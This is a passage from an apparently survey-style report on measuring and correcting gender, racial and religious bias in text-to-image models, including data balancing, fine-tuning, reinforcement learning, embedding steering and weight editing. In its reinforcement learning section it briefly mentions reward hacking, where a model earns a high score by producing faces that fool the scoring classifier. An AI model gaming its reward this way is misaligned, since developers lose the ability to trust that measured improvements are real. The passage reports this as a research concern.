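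Weighting also can't bring back a kind of picture that a filter has removed completely. This could matter for religion if a filter for swastikas also removes temple pictures, as GLIDE's may have done. Counting words such as "temple" in the captions before and after filtering would show how many of these pictures were lost, but OpenAI published figures only for "woman" and "man".

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particular problems, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. Loosening the broad filters provided more training data and was meant to reduce the model's bias against generating women. The card doesn't compare DALL-E 3 with a version trained under the old filters. By default, DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who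 looked white, female and young, but OpenAI describes similar biases in DALL-E 2, so the new filters may not be the reason.

Looser filters may also lead to unwanted sexual content. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes responded to harmless prompts with suggestive pictures, especially of women. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to the filters, but keeping more sexualised pictures of women in the training data could plausibly contribute.

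### Balancing a whole dataset

A developer who wants something other than the web's own shares has to choose a target and find out who is in each picture. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested how much balancing helps by training more than 150 CLIP models on web data. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is the difference between a group's share of the data and its target share. Association bias is the difference between groups in how often they appear with a label, such as an occupation. If $s$ is 1 for pictures of women and 0 for pictures of men, and $y$ is 1 for pictures of nurses, the association bias for nurses is:

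$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid s = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid s = 0]\,\right|$$

Suppose a dataset has 500 women and 500 men, and 90 of its 100 nurses are women. If the target is an even split, the dataset has no representation bias. But 18% of the women and 2% of the men are nurses, so the association bias is 0.16.

To remove both kinds, the researchers inferred gender and occupation from the pictures and captions. An algorithm then assigned each picture-caption pair a probability of being kept, so that the genders matched their target shares and gender no longer correlated with any occupation on the list. This kept about 90% of the data. In some versions, they also removed correlations between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases. Otherwise, a model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and other pictures show men with machines.

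Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that balancing reduced both kinds of bias but left much of the association bias, and they conclude that it is useful but not sufficient. In one test, they showed a newer CLIP-like model a random picture of a man and one of a woman, and had it choose which person had a given job. For the most skewed job, the gap between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more varied photographs.

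Some CLIP models were switched between original and balanced data during training. A model's general preference for "man" or "woman" depended mostly on the data it saw last, even if that was only the final 10%. Its associations between gender and occupations changed gradually with the total time it spent on balanced data, regardless of the order. A short period of fine-tuning on balanced data may therefore correct the general preference but have little effect on the occupational associations. CLIP doesn't generate images, so these results may not hold for models that do.

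Balancing the data removed more pictures with people than pictures without them, which improved CLIP's classification of objects but made it worse at matching pictures with captions. With better-filtered data and the newer model, balancing no longer reduced quality. Removing the correlations with related objects reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once.

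Captions cause a further problem for image generators, because they state gender more often for female mechanics than for male ones. A developer might balance the training pictures of mechanics at 50 women and 50 men. At the rates Seshadri and colleagues found in LAION, the captions for 16 of the women and 35 of the men would not state gender, so a neutral prompt could still produce about 70% men. The developer would have to balance the pictures with these captions separately or rewrite the captions.

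Balancing the training data by religion is harder because most pictures don't show a person's religion. A developer could still use captions that name a religion, and remove any correlation between words such as "Muslim" and words about violence.

After balancing a dataset, researchers still have to train a model on it, and Smith and colleagues note that full retraining is often too expensive. In recent work, researchers mostly fine-tune an already trained model instead, often changing only a small number of its weights.

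### Fine-tuning on synthetic pictures

In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) at Runway, a company that makes AI image and video tools, generated new pictures so that they didn't have to label ones from the web. They wrote prompts that combined 170 professions with 57 ethnicities and with different genders, ages, clothes and places. GPT-3.5 added details to the prompts, and Stable Diffusion XL made about 89,000 pictures from them. The prompts were split about evenly between men and women, and only 596 specified a non-binary person.

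The researchers call training on these pictures "diversity fine-tuning". They tried it on two models, once with captions that stated gender and ethnicity and once with captions that left them out. They then generated images from 340 neutral prompts with ten seeds each, and used BLIP-2 to label the people in them.

| Model | Women before | Women after, captions state gender | Women after, captions omit gender |
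|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 31% | 47% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32% | 31% | 38% |

Esposito and colleagues report that their method improved fairness by 97.7% for perceived gender and 150% for perceived skin tone. These percentages are changes in ratios. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the number of women per man rose from 0.45 to 0.89, and the number of people with dark skin per person with light skin rose from 0.22 to 0.55. As shares of all the images, women rose by 16 percentage points and people with dark skin by 14. The skin-tone figure is much less certain, because BLIP-2's skin-tone labels matched hand labels for only 63.4% of a sample of 750 images, compared with 99.9% for its gender labels.

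The ratio also combines all the prompts, so opposite skews can cancel out.

In Stable Diffusion XL, fine-tuning on captions that stated gender did not change the results for neutral prompts, while captions that omitted gender increased the share of women. We would expect this if a model learns "female doctor" and "doctor" separately. But in Stable Diffusion 1.5, both kinds of caption had a large effect, and captions without gender produced a far higher share of women than the training set, which was roughly even. The researchers leave explaining this difference to future work.

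In another experiment, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 11,900 pictures of people with dark skin raised the share of such people in its output from 18% to 81%. Fine-tuning on a mix of skin tones led to output with 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark skin. Fine-tuning can therefore replace one skew with another, so developers have to choose the mix carefully.

The fine-tuned model's pictures looked no worse. In paired comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for its faces 64.1% of the time and for its realism 55.1% of the time. This test used the version that produced 61% women, not the more balanced one that produced the 97.7% figure. The improvement may also come from the training pictures, which a newer and better model had made.

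### Training towards a target distribution

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model using pictures it generated itself, rather than a new set of pictures. They measured the balance in those pictures and adjusted the model to bring that balance closer to a target, which can be an even split or anything else the developer chooses.

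The main part of their method is the distributional alignment loss. For each prompt, the model generates a batch of 24 images, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face is male or female. A program then decides which images should change. For an even split, this is like tossing a coin 24 times to get a list of target genders, then matching the list to the images so that they need as little change as possible, with the "woman" targets going to the faces that already look most female. The program averages over all possible lists, which gives each image a most likely target $y_i$ and a confidence $c_i$ in that target.

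With two genders, we can work out the result from the coin tosses alone. The ten images that look most like women get the target "woman" with at least 84% confidence, and the ten that look most like men get "man" with the same confidence. The four in the middle fall below the researchers' threshold of 80%, so they don't count toward the loss. If a batch for "engineer" shows 22 men and two women, the two women should stay women, eight of the men should become women, and ten should stay men.

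The loss is the average error of the classifier's predictions against these targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \geq C]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(h(x_i), y_i)$$

$N$ is the number of images, $C$ is the confidence threshold and $h(x_i)$ is the classifier's output for image $x_i$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the target gender a high probability.

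On its own, this loss could ruin the images, so Shen and colleagues added two others. One penalises differences from the image that the original model makes with the same prompt and noise. This penalty is 25 times weaker for faces that need to change than for images that already have the right gender. The other loss keeps each face similar to the nearest match in a collection of real faces.

Training with these losses works backwards from the finished picture through about 20 denoising steps. Because each step depends on the one before, the exact calculation produces very large, erratic adjustments. In a simple test, training this way made no progress in 1,000 rounds. The researchers solved this by treating the input to each step as fixed and giving every step equal influence.

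They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the gap between the shares of men and women for each occupation, averaged over occupations. In most experiments they trained small sets of added weights (LoRA) without changing the original weights. They also tried training only five soft tokens, which are learned embeddings placed before the prompt that don't correspond to real words.

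| Part trained | Average gender gap |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 |
| Five soft tokens | 0.24 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 |
| Denoising network | 0.22 |
| Text encoder and denoising network | 0.17 |

A gap of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.23 to about 62 to 38. With 60 images per occupation, a balanced model would show a gap of about 0.10 by chance, so these figures make the fine-tuned models look less balanced than they are.

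Training both the text encoder and the denoising network gives the lowest score, but Shen and colleagues recommend training only the text encoder or the soft tokens. When they trained the denoising network, it sometimes produced unnatural skin. It also learned to make faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but the lead author saw as the other. The researchers used a separate classifier for the final scores, but two classifiers can share weaknesses, so part of the improvement from 0.23 to 0.17 may not be real.

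Training for gender balance alone did not reduce the racial gap, and training for racial balance alone slightly increased the gender gap, from 0.67 to 0.74. When the researchers trained for both together, the gender gap fell to 0.16 and the racial gap fell from 0.42 to 0.09. They also set a target of 75% young and 25% old people, and the fine-tuned model produced 24.8% old people on average. Developers can therefore use this method to match uneven targets, such as workforce shares.

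The improvement partly carried over to prompts unlike those used in training. For 40 captions from LAION, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the average gender gap fell from 0.60 to 0.32. It fell from 0.87 to 0.17 for a bartender making a mint julep, but only from 0.76 to 0.59 for a portrait of a flamenco dancer. For sports, which the researchers added to the training prompts in a later experiment, it fell from 0.56 to 0.37. This is consistent with Plitsis and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model can look balanced on standard job prompts and still be heavily skewed on more detailed ones.

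### Reinforcement learning on newer models

Several later papers use newer models or train fewer weights. *LightFair* (2025) fine-tunes only the text encoder, which it describes as an overlooked source of bias that the denoising network amplifies. It uses the fine-tuned encoder for only part of the denoising process, to limit the effect on image quality.

Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a method they call Fair-GRPO. For each prompt, classifiers count the people in each gender, age and racial group. If $n$ of $N$ images show a particular gender, the reward for each of them is approximately:

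$$r = \log\frac{N - n}{n}$$

In a batch of 12 images of men and four of women, each image of a woman receives a reward of 1.10 and each image of a man receives −1.10. All rewards are zero when the batch has eight of each.

Chen and colleagues report better balance across the three attributes without a loss of image quality. They also examine reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, for example by making faces that fool the classifier. They criticise Shen and colleagues' method for the prohibitive cost of fine-tuning on balanced datasets. This misdescribes the method, which generates its own images during training. Training took about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, which is expensive for a hobbyist but not for a company that trains image models.

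Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a set of images for including every group at least once. For each group, the program finds the image in the set that best represents it, then adds up these best scores. If group $d$ appears with probability $q_d$, the expected score for a set of $k$ images is:

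$$\sum_d \left[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\right]$$

With two images per set, a model that generates men 90% of the time scores 0.99 for men and 0.19 for women, or 1.18 in total. An even split scores 0.75 for each, or 1.50, the highest possible total. The even split scores higher because adding a first woman to a set raises the total much more than adding a second man, which raises it by almost nothing.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev on prompts about people with no stated job, then tested them on 200 occupations, with 16 images per occupation. They used a score that is 1 when the groups are equally common across all the images. For five racial groups, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 in Stable Diffusion and from 0.39 to 0.58 in FLUX, according to a classifier they hadn't used in training. Automatic measures of image quality stayed about the same or improved slightly.

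The results for gender in FLUX were much weaker. Before fine-tuning, the model drew 91% women for a sample of the training prompts but 65% men for the occupations. Training pushed it towards drawing more men, which didn't help with the occupations, where the proportion of men stayed at 65%. A comparison model with a reward based on Fair-GRPO reached 71% men. Testing only the training prompts would have shown an improvement, because the proportion that produced both men and women rose from 48% to 62%.

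Onoda and colleagues then trained FLUX on other occupations instead. The gender score rose from 0.71 to 0.80, equivalent to the gender split changing from about 65–35 to 60–40. But the proportion of occupations with both men and women among their 16 images rose only from 52% to 56%. A model that split every occupation evenly would almost always produce both. The overall score doesn't show that the model still drew only one gender for almost half of the occupations.

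The same problem affects the researchers' statement that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was already close to gender-balanced. That is true of all its images combined, but it doesn't show that the model draws both men and women as nurses.

This kind of reinforcement learning can only reward images that the model already makes. In the hospital audit, for example, none of the 3,000 nurses from six models was a man. The method gives some reward to the nurse who looks most like a man, but Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that it can't create a group the model never generates. Shen and colleagues' loss can still push the model toward generating men, because it sets "man" as the target for ten images in a batch of 24 even if all 24 show women.

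### Side effects

Shen and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned model with the original on 19 prompts from real users, most of them unrelated to jobs. The pictures were generally similar, but some faces had an unnatural texture, some cartoons were noisier, and Snoop Dogg was harder to recognise. They caution that this comparison rests on the lead author's impression of a few images. When they trained the model on several kinds of prompt at once, it seemed to blend male and female features in one person more often.

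A fine-tuned model should still follow a prompt that states a gender. Shen and colleagues' model still drew women for "a beautiful painting of woman", though they tested only one prompt of this kind in detail. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) warns that models adjusted to draw more female doctors often struggle when a user asks for a male one. The warning covers bias corrections in general, not just fine-tuning, but it is a reason for audits to include prompts that state a gender as well as neutral ones.

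The correction may not last either, because people often fine-tune open models further to add a style or a character. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) tested the effect of further fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after direct edits to its weights had reduced gender bias. Four kinds of fine-tuning each weakened the correction in all six professions tested. Corrections made by fine-tuning could fade in the same way, but this experiment didn't include them.

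### Religion as a target

These fine-tuning studies targeted gender, race or skin tone, and sometimes age, but none tried to correct religious bias. Balancing race doesn't indirectly correct it either. Shen and colleagues combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group because classifiers had trouble telling some racial categories apart, so a model could meet their racial target without generating anyone who looks Middle Eastern. Onoda and colleagues left Middle Eastern people out of their categories.

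Fine-tuning a model for other purposes may also change how it depicts religion. Esposito and colleagues used prompts that combined "wearing ethnic clothes" with 57 ethnicities, which could have put headscarves and turbans into the training pictures. They didn't measure whether the fine-tuned model showed them more often in response to neutral prompts.

The distributional alignment loss could work for religion in some cases, since it needs only a classifier and a target distribution. Buildings would be the easiest place to start, because a classifier can usually distinguish a church from a mosque or a Hindu temple. A developer could fine-tune a model on prompts such as "a place of worship" to correct its lean towards churches, but would still have to decide what share of the images should show each type of building.

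Fine-tuning a model to show a target share of Muslims in images of people would mostly train it to add headscarves and beards. A better target might be for religious markers to appear no more often in images of "a terrorist" than in images of "a person". The developer could measure the rate for "a person" from the model's own output, and wouldn't have to decide how many people of each religion to show.

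## Correcting a trained model without retraining it

Developers can correct a model without fine-tuning it by changing the denoising steps, the embedding that guides them, or the weights directly. Most of these methods need no new pictures, and one edits the weights in less than a second.

### Steering the denoising steps

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) introduced Fair Diffusion in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*. A lookup table lists the subjects, such as firefighters, that need correcting. For each image of a listed subject, a program picks a gender at random, with probabilities set by the developer. If it picks "female", it pushes the image towards "female person" and away from "male person" during denoising, and it does the reverse if it picks "male". The prompt doesn't change.

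The push is an extra term added to the ordinary guided prediction $\hat{\epsilon}$:

$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{fair}} = \hat{\epsilon} + \gamma(x_t, e, s_e)$$

Here $e$ stands for the two gender descriptions, and $s_e$ for the strength and direction of the push for each. The term $\gamma$ comes from semantic guidance, a technique that alters only the parts of the prediction that the added descriptions affect most. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the published settings limit the changes to the top 5% of values and start the push after 10 of 50 steps. The layout has mostly formed by then, which probably explains why a corrected picture tends to keep the original composition.

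Before testing the correction, Friedrich and colleagues compared the bias in LAION, CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used CLIP to find 1.83 million LAION-5B pictures that matched "A photo of the face of a [occupation]" for more than 150 occupations. They then generated 250 images per occupation with the same prompts and used FairFace to label gender in both sets. Stable Diffusion amplified the gender skew for 56% of the occupations, reduced it for 22%, and came within four percentage points of the LAION share for the other 22%.

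The 56% figure is probably too high. CLIP selected pictures by their appearance, regardless of their captions, so the LAION set includes pictures of women with captions that state their gender. Seshadri and colleagues found that such captions account for much of the apparent amplification. A sample of 250 images also has a margin of error of up to six points, so chance would move some occupations out of the four-point band.

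For CLIP, the researchers used an association test like the one Krojer and colleagues ran. CLIP's embeddings associated science, relative to arts, more strongly with pictures of men than with pictures of women (effect size 0.63). The effect rose to 1.48 when they compared white men with Black women, but that test used only three pictures of each group.

Fair Diffusion brought the gender shares much closer together. The researchers divided the occupations into 64 that leaned towards women in LAION and 86 that leaned towards men. When the method selected each gender equally often, the median share of women in both groups was between 46% and 54%, though some individual occupations stayed further from balance. For "dishwasher", the model often drew the machine instead of a person.

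Fair Diffusion worked less well when its instructions pushed towards one gender without pushing away from the other, and Stable Diffusion seemed to represent "gender" and "non-binary person" poorly as directions. The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), adds a test on age. Stable Diffusion produced mostly people aged 20 to 39, while Fair Diffusion produced roughly equal numbers of people under 20, from 20 to 39, and 40 or over.

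### Moving the embedding

A developer can instead change the embedding once, before denoising starts. ITI-GEN, a 2023 method, does this by adding learned tokens to the prompt, much like the soft tokens that Shen and colleagues trained.

In *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) added a small network after the text encoder. They trained it to place the embedding of "an image of a doctor" equally far from those for a male and a female doctor, while keeping all three close to their original positions. Across 150 occupations, the average distance from an even gender split fell from 44.7 to 36.3 percentage points, roughly equivalent to going from 95–5 to 86–14. For 20 emotion prompts, such as "a confident person", it fell from 46.5 to 21.1 points. Most of the skew for occupations remained, so equal distances between embeddings are a poor guide to what the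 denoising network will draw.

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, avoid training altogether. They take a prompt that names a profession, add an attribute such as "female", and subtract the first embedding from the second. Averaging the result over ten professions gives a direction for the attribute:

$$v_A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[E(T_k \oplus A) - E(T_k)\right]$$

$E$ is the text encoder, $T_k$ is the prompt for profession $k$, $T_k \oplus A$ is the same prompt with the attribute, and $K$ is 10. The researchers scale $v_A$ to length 1 and add it to the embedding of a new prompt with strength $\alpha$:

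$$e_{\text{new}} = e_{\text{prompt}} + \alpha v_A$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, "a mechanic" was (2, 1), and the direction for "female" was (0.6, 0.8). Adding that direction at a strength of 1.25 would move the prompt to (2.75, 2). A program picks a direction at random for each image, so a set of images should contain both genders.

Using several professions is important because when the researchers calculated the direction from "mechanic" alone, 96% of the carpenters were still men. They also found that the directions for "male" and "female" point partly the same way, perhaps because both words imply a human subject, so adding "male" is not the same as subtracting "female".

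Their main test used FLUX.1-dev and four professions. Three were new, but the researchers had also used the fourth, "mechanic", to calculate the directions. They stored 14 directions: two for gender, four for race and eight for combinations such as "Black female". The next table shows the results for the combined directions, with 100 images per profession. Diversity is normalised entropy, where 1 means all groups are equally common.

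| Profession | Gender diversity, before → after | Racial diversity, before → after | Concept coherence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

The coherence score measures whether the person in a generated image still looks like they have the stated job, such as nurse. Three models that answer questions about pictures each estimate the probability that the person has that job, and the score is the average. Real photographs of carpenters had a median score above 0.45, while unrelated pictures scored below 0.25. Two older methods, DebiasVL and Concept Algebra, also produced more images of female mechanics, but coherence fell from 0.64 to 0.52 with DebiasVL and 0.55 with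 Concept Algebra.

The entropy of 0.68 for nurses corresponds to only about 18% men, so the result is weaker than it looks. About half the images should have shown a man, which means roughly two thirds of the attempts to produce one failed. Directions for gender alone did better, with an entropy of 0.95, or about 37% men. In a separate test, images of nurses changed to men only at a strength of about 1.5, whereas images of carpenters changed to women at about 0.75. The main test used 1.25 for every profession, which was probably too weak for nurses. The strength could be increased, since coherence dropped sharply only above 3.

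Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were similar for most professions, but gender diversity for flight attendants reached only 0.53, which corresponds to about 12% men. The method also applies one direction to the whole image, so "a team of doctors" could be all women in one image and all men in the next.

### Editing the weights

A third option is to change what the model does with a word. Cross-attention layers link the prompt to the picture using two matrices. One turns each word's embedding into a key, which determines the regions that the word influences. The other turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Neither calculation depends on the noise or on the unfinished picture, so a developer can edit the matrices using text alone.

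Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) do this with a method called TIME, which they present in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It takes a source prompt, such as "a CEO", and a destination prompt, such as "a female CEO". For each word of the source prompt, let $c_i$ be its embedding and $v_i^*$ the value that the same word has in the destination prompt. TIME looks for a new matrix $W'$, close to the old matrix $W$, that gives the source words the destination values. It minimises:

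$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in reaching the destination values, and the second is the penalty for changing the matrix. Because both are squares, an exact solution exists and no training is necessary:

$$W' = \left(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\right)\left(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The left bracket adds the old matrix, weighted by $\lambda$, to the new pairs of embeddings and values. The right bracket, in which $I$ is the identity matrix, divides by the total weight behind each direction in the embedding space. If these were single numbers, with $W = 2$, $c = 1$ and $v^* = 4$, the result would be $(2\lambda + 4)/(\lambda + 1)$, which is 2.2 when $\lambda$ is 9, 3 when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 3.8 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore makes a stronger edit. TIME uses the same formula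 for the keys.

The edit changes 2.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's diffusion weights and takes about 0.4 seconds. To correct gender bias, the researchers edited each of 35 professions towards its less common gender and searched for the $\lambda$ that brought the gender split closest to even. They then tested other prompts, such as "a CEO laughing". They also tried correcting all the professions at once with a single $\lambda$.

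| Profession | Women, original | Women, edited separately | Women, all edited together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 99% | 56% | 83% |
| Teacher | 85% | 35% | 25% |
| Hairdresser | 72% | 54% | 67% |
| Lawyer | 29% | 62% | 50% |
| CEO | 4% | 35% | 33% |
| Farmer | 2% | 50% | 33% |

Editing each profession separately reduced the average bias score from 0.57 to 0.28, where 1 means only one gender appears, but the edits overshot for teachers and lawyers. Editing all the professions together reduced the score only to 0.48, because each edit also affected other jobs. For example, the edit that made the model show more women as software developers also made it show more women as CEOs.

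The edits also affected other subjects. In a broader test with changes such as turning dogs green, 68% of images for nearby prompts, such as "a cat", correctly stayed the same, down from 90%. Prompts that stated a gender mostly still worked. After edits towards men, requests for a woman in the job produced women 99.7% of the time, compared with 100% before. After edits towards women, requests for a man produced men 88% of the time, down from 94%. The drop for men partly supports the concern that a corrected model may struggle when a user asks for a male doctor.

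Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, reduce this spill-over by naming the concepts that should stay the same. If $E$ is the set of concepts to edit and $P$ the set to preserve, the new matrix is:

$$W' = \left(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} W c_j c_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

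The sums over $E$ do the same work as in TIME. The sums over $P$ replace the general penalty with specific examples, each of which pairs a preserved concept with the value it already has. The targets are different too. Instead of replacing "doctor" with "female doctor", the method adds some of each attribute to the original concept:

$$v_i^* = W(c_i + \alpha_1 a_1 + \alpha_2 a_2 + \dots)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female", and the $\alpha$ values determine how much of each to add. Nobody can calculate in advance which values will produce an even split, so a program finds them by repeated edits. It generates test images for each profession, measures the gender split with CLIP, and sets the $\alpha$ values in proportion to how far the split is from the target. It then updates the weights and repeats. When a profession comes within five percentage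 points of its target, the program moves it to the preserved set, so that later edits don't undo the correction.

Suppose the target is for 50% of the CEOs in generated images to be women, and the original model's share is 6%. The first edit has to close a gap of 44 points. If it raises the share to 35%, the remaining gap is 15 points, so the next edit is about a third as strong. The same procedure works for any target ratio.

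Across 35 professions, with 250 images each, the average bias score fell from 0.67 to 0.22, equivalent to a gender split going from about 83–17 to 61–39. TIME scored 0.44 in the same test, or 0.31 when the researchers added their preservation term. A profession within five points of an even split would score at most 0.10, so many must have drifted after the program froze them, or passed by chance on the test images. CLIP both guided the edits and measured the result, which could make the method look better than it is.

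Li and colleagues got a much smaller improvement when they tested Unified Concept Editing on their 150 occupations. The average distance from an even split fell from 44.7 to 38.0 points, or from about 95–5 to 88–12. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and their occupations were more skewed to begin with, but the difference suggests that the original result may not hold for other lists of jobs.

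Preserving chosen concepts still leaves some problems with combinations of words. Gandikota and colleagues found that "person" produced 50% men but "successful person" produced 88%. Correcting one attribute can skew another, as when 96% of the images for "a native american person" showed men. To limit the effect on related concepts, *MIST* (2024) edits the weights using only the marker at the end of the prompt, which captures the prompt's overall meaning.

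### Depiction bias when the prompt fixes the gender

All these methods aim to change how many men and women appear. Chakraborty and colleagues instead try to correct depiction bias in images whose prompts already state the gender. For example, a model may show a male engineer working at a machine but a female engineer posing for the camera.

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ on 20 occupations, from electricians to hairdressers. The multimodal language model Gemini 3.5 Flash described each image under eight headings, such as activity, gaze and objects, with instructions never to mention gender. A program grouped the phrases from these descriptions into between 533 and 599 visual concepts per generator. The researchers fixed this list before comparing the images of men and women, so they couldn't select concepts based on differences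 between the two.

Their role-specific gap for a concept is the difference between women and men, minus the same difference in portraits with no stated job. Suppose 60% of female engineers and 30% of male engineers look at the camera, compared with 55% of women and 50% of men in plain portraits. The gap is then 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. To evaluate a correction, the researchers added up the sizes of these gaps, ignoring their direction, and divided the total by the original total:

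$$\text{gap left} = \frac{\sum_k |\text{gap}_k^{\text{corrected}}|}{\sum_k |\text{gap}_k^{\text{original}}|}$$

They also gave each image a stereotype score for how closely it resembles the generator's usual depiction of women. They learned this pattern from the other 19 occupations, so no job defined its own stereotype. The effect size is the average difference in score between the woman and the man in each pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

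Every generator showed women performing a task less often than men and posing more often. This difference was generally larger in jobs with few women. Men were also more likely to hold tools, such as a hose or a gavel. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation.

These are averages, and the paper's example pairs are those with the largest gaps. In a set of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, women performed a task 6 percentage points less often than men by Gemini's labels, and 19 points less often by those of a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two results agree on the direction of the bias but not on its size, and no human labelled the images.

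The researchers' correction, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), relies on the fact that layout forms early. For the first $K$ steps, the sampler averages the predictions for the two genders:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\hat{\epsilon}(x_t, c_{\text{man}}) + \hat{\epsilon}(x_t, c_{\text{woman}})\right]$$

After that, it follows only the requested prompt. The average favours layouts that are plausible for both a man and a woman in the job, without committing the picture to either gender. $K$ ranges from 6 of 28 steps in FLUX to 20 of 50 in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Following a single gender early on was much less reliable and produced the requested gender in only 76 to 82% of images.

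They also tested Fair Diffusion, which can guide an image away from any concept, not just a gender. For each occupation, they gave it the concepts most typical of the men's and women's images, and it guided each gender's images away from that gender's stereotype. The next table compares the two corrections on image pairs that they hadn't used to find the concepts.

| Measure | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev | PixArt-Σ |
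|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size, original | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Effect size, Fair Diffusion | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Effect size, EAM | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Role-specific gap left, Fair Diffusion | 129% | 71% | 105% | 88% |
| Role-specific gap left, EAM | 38% | 28% | 42% | 40% |
| Requested gender shown, EAM | 95.2% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 100% |

In Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion almost eliminates the effect size but increases the role-specific gap. This happens because the effect size is signed, so differences in opposite directions cancel. For example, if two concepts each differ by 20 points in the stereotyped direction and guidance reverses one of them, the signed differences sum to zero, but the gaps still total 40 points. Fair Diffusion often swapped the roles instead of having both people work. In one pair, guidance gave the mop to the woman and left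 the man idle.

EAM left a much smaller role-specific gap in every generator. It also had the smaller effect size in all but Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the two methods were almost equal. Some of the remaining gap is noise, since a sum of absolute differences is almost never zero in a finite sample. EAM also has side effects. Women performed a task 3 to 10 percentage points more often than before, but men did so 2 to 6 points less often, so part of the improvement comes from showing fewer men performing tasks. Perceived skin tone changed in about half of the pairs, and women wore slightly more jewellery. Differences that form later in denoising, such as smiles and clothes, shrank by only 13 to 28%.

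A method can produce equal numbers of men and women and still stereotype them. If a correction yields 50 male and 50 female firefighters, the headcount is balanced even if 40 of the men and only 20 of the women are fighting fires. The headcounts for Fair Diffusion, Embedding Arithmetic, TIME and Unified Concept Editing therefore can't show whether these methods stereotype in this way. The coherence score can't show this either, because a woman in uniform smiling at the camera is still recognisable as a firefighter.

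The problem may be worse for some of these methods than others. Embedding Arithmetic acts from the first step, as the word "female" in a prompt would, so it could easily introduce the pose along with the woman. Fair Diffusion starts later when it corrects a neutral prompt, so the woman might keep the layout of an image of a man at work. Chakraborty and colleagues tested only prompts that stated a gender, so their results don't show whether the methods differ in this way. Researchers could find out by running the same audit on corrected images from neutral prompts.

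### Cost and access

Corrections during denoising add the most time per image, while edited weights add almost none once the edit is complete. The times in seconds come from Li and colleagues, who needed 424 seconds to make 100 images with the original model.

| Method | Preparation | Cost of making images |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | Choose the words and rates | 1,463 seconds per 100 images |
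| EAM | Generate test images to choose $K$ | About 1.2 times the original |
| Fair Mapping | Train for 50 minutes on 150 occupations | 434 seconds per 100 images |
| Embedding Arithmetic | Calculate 14 directions | Almost no extra cost |
| TIME | 0.4 seconds per edit, plus test images | No extra cost |
| Unified Concept Editing | Under a minute per update, plus test images | 426 seconds per 100 images |

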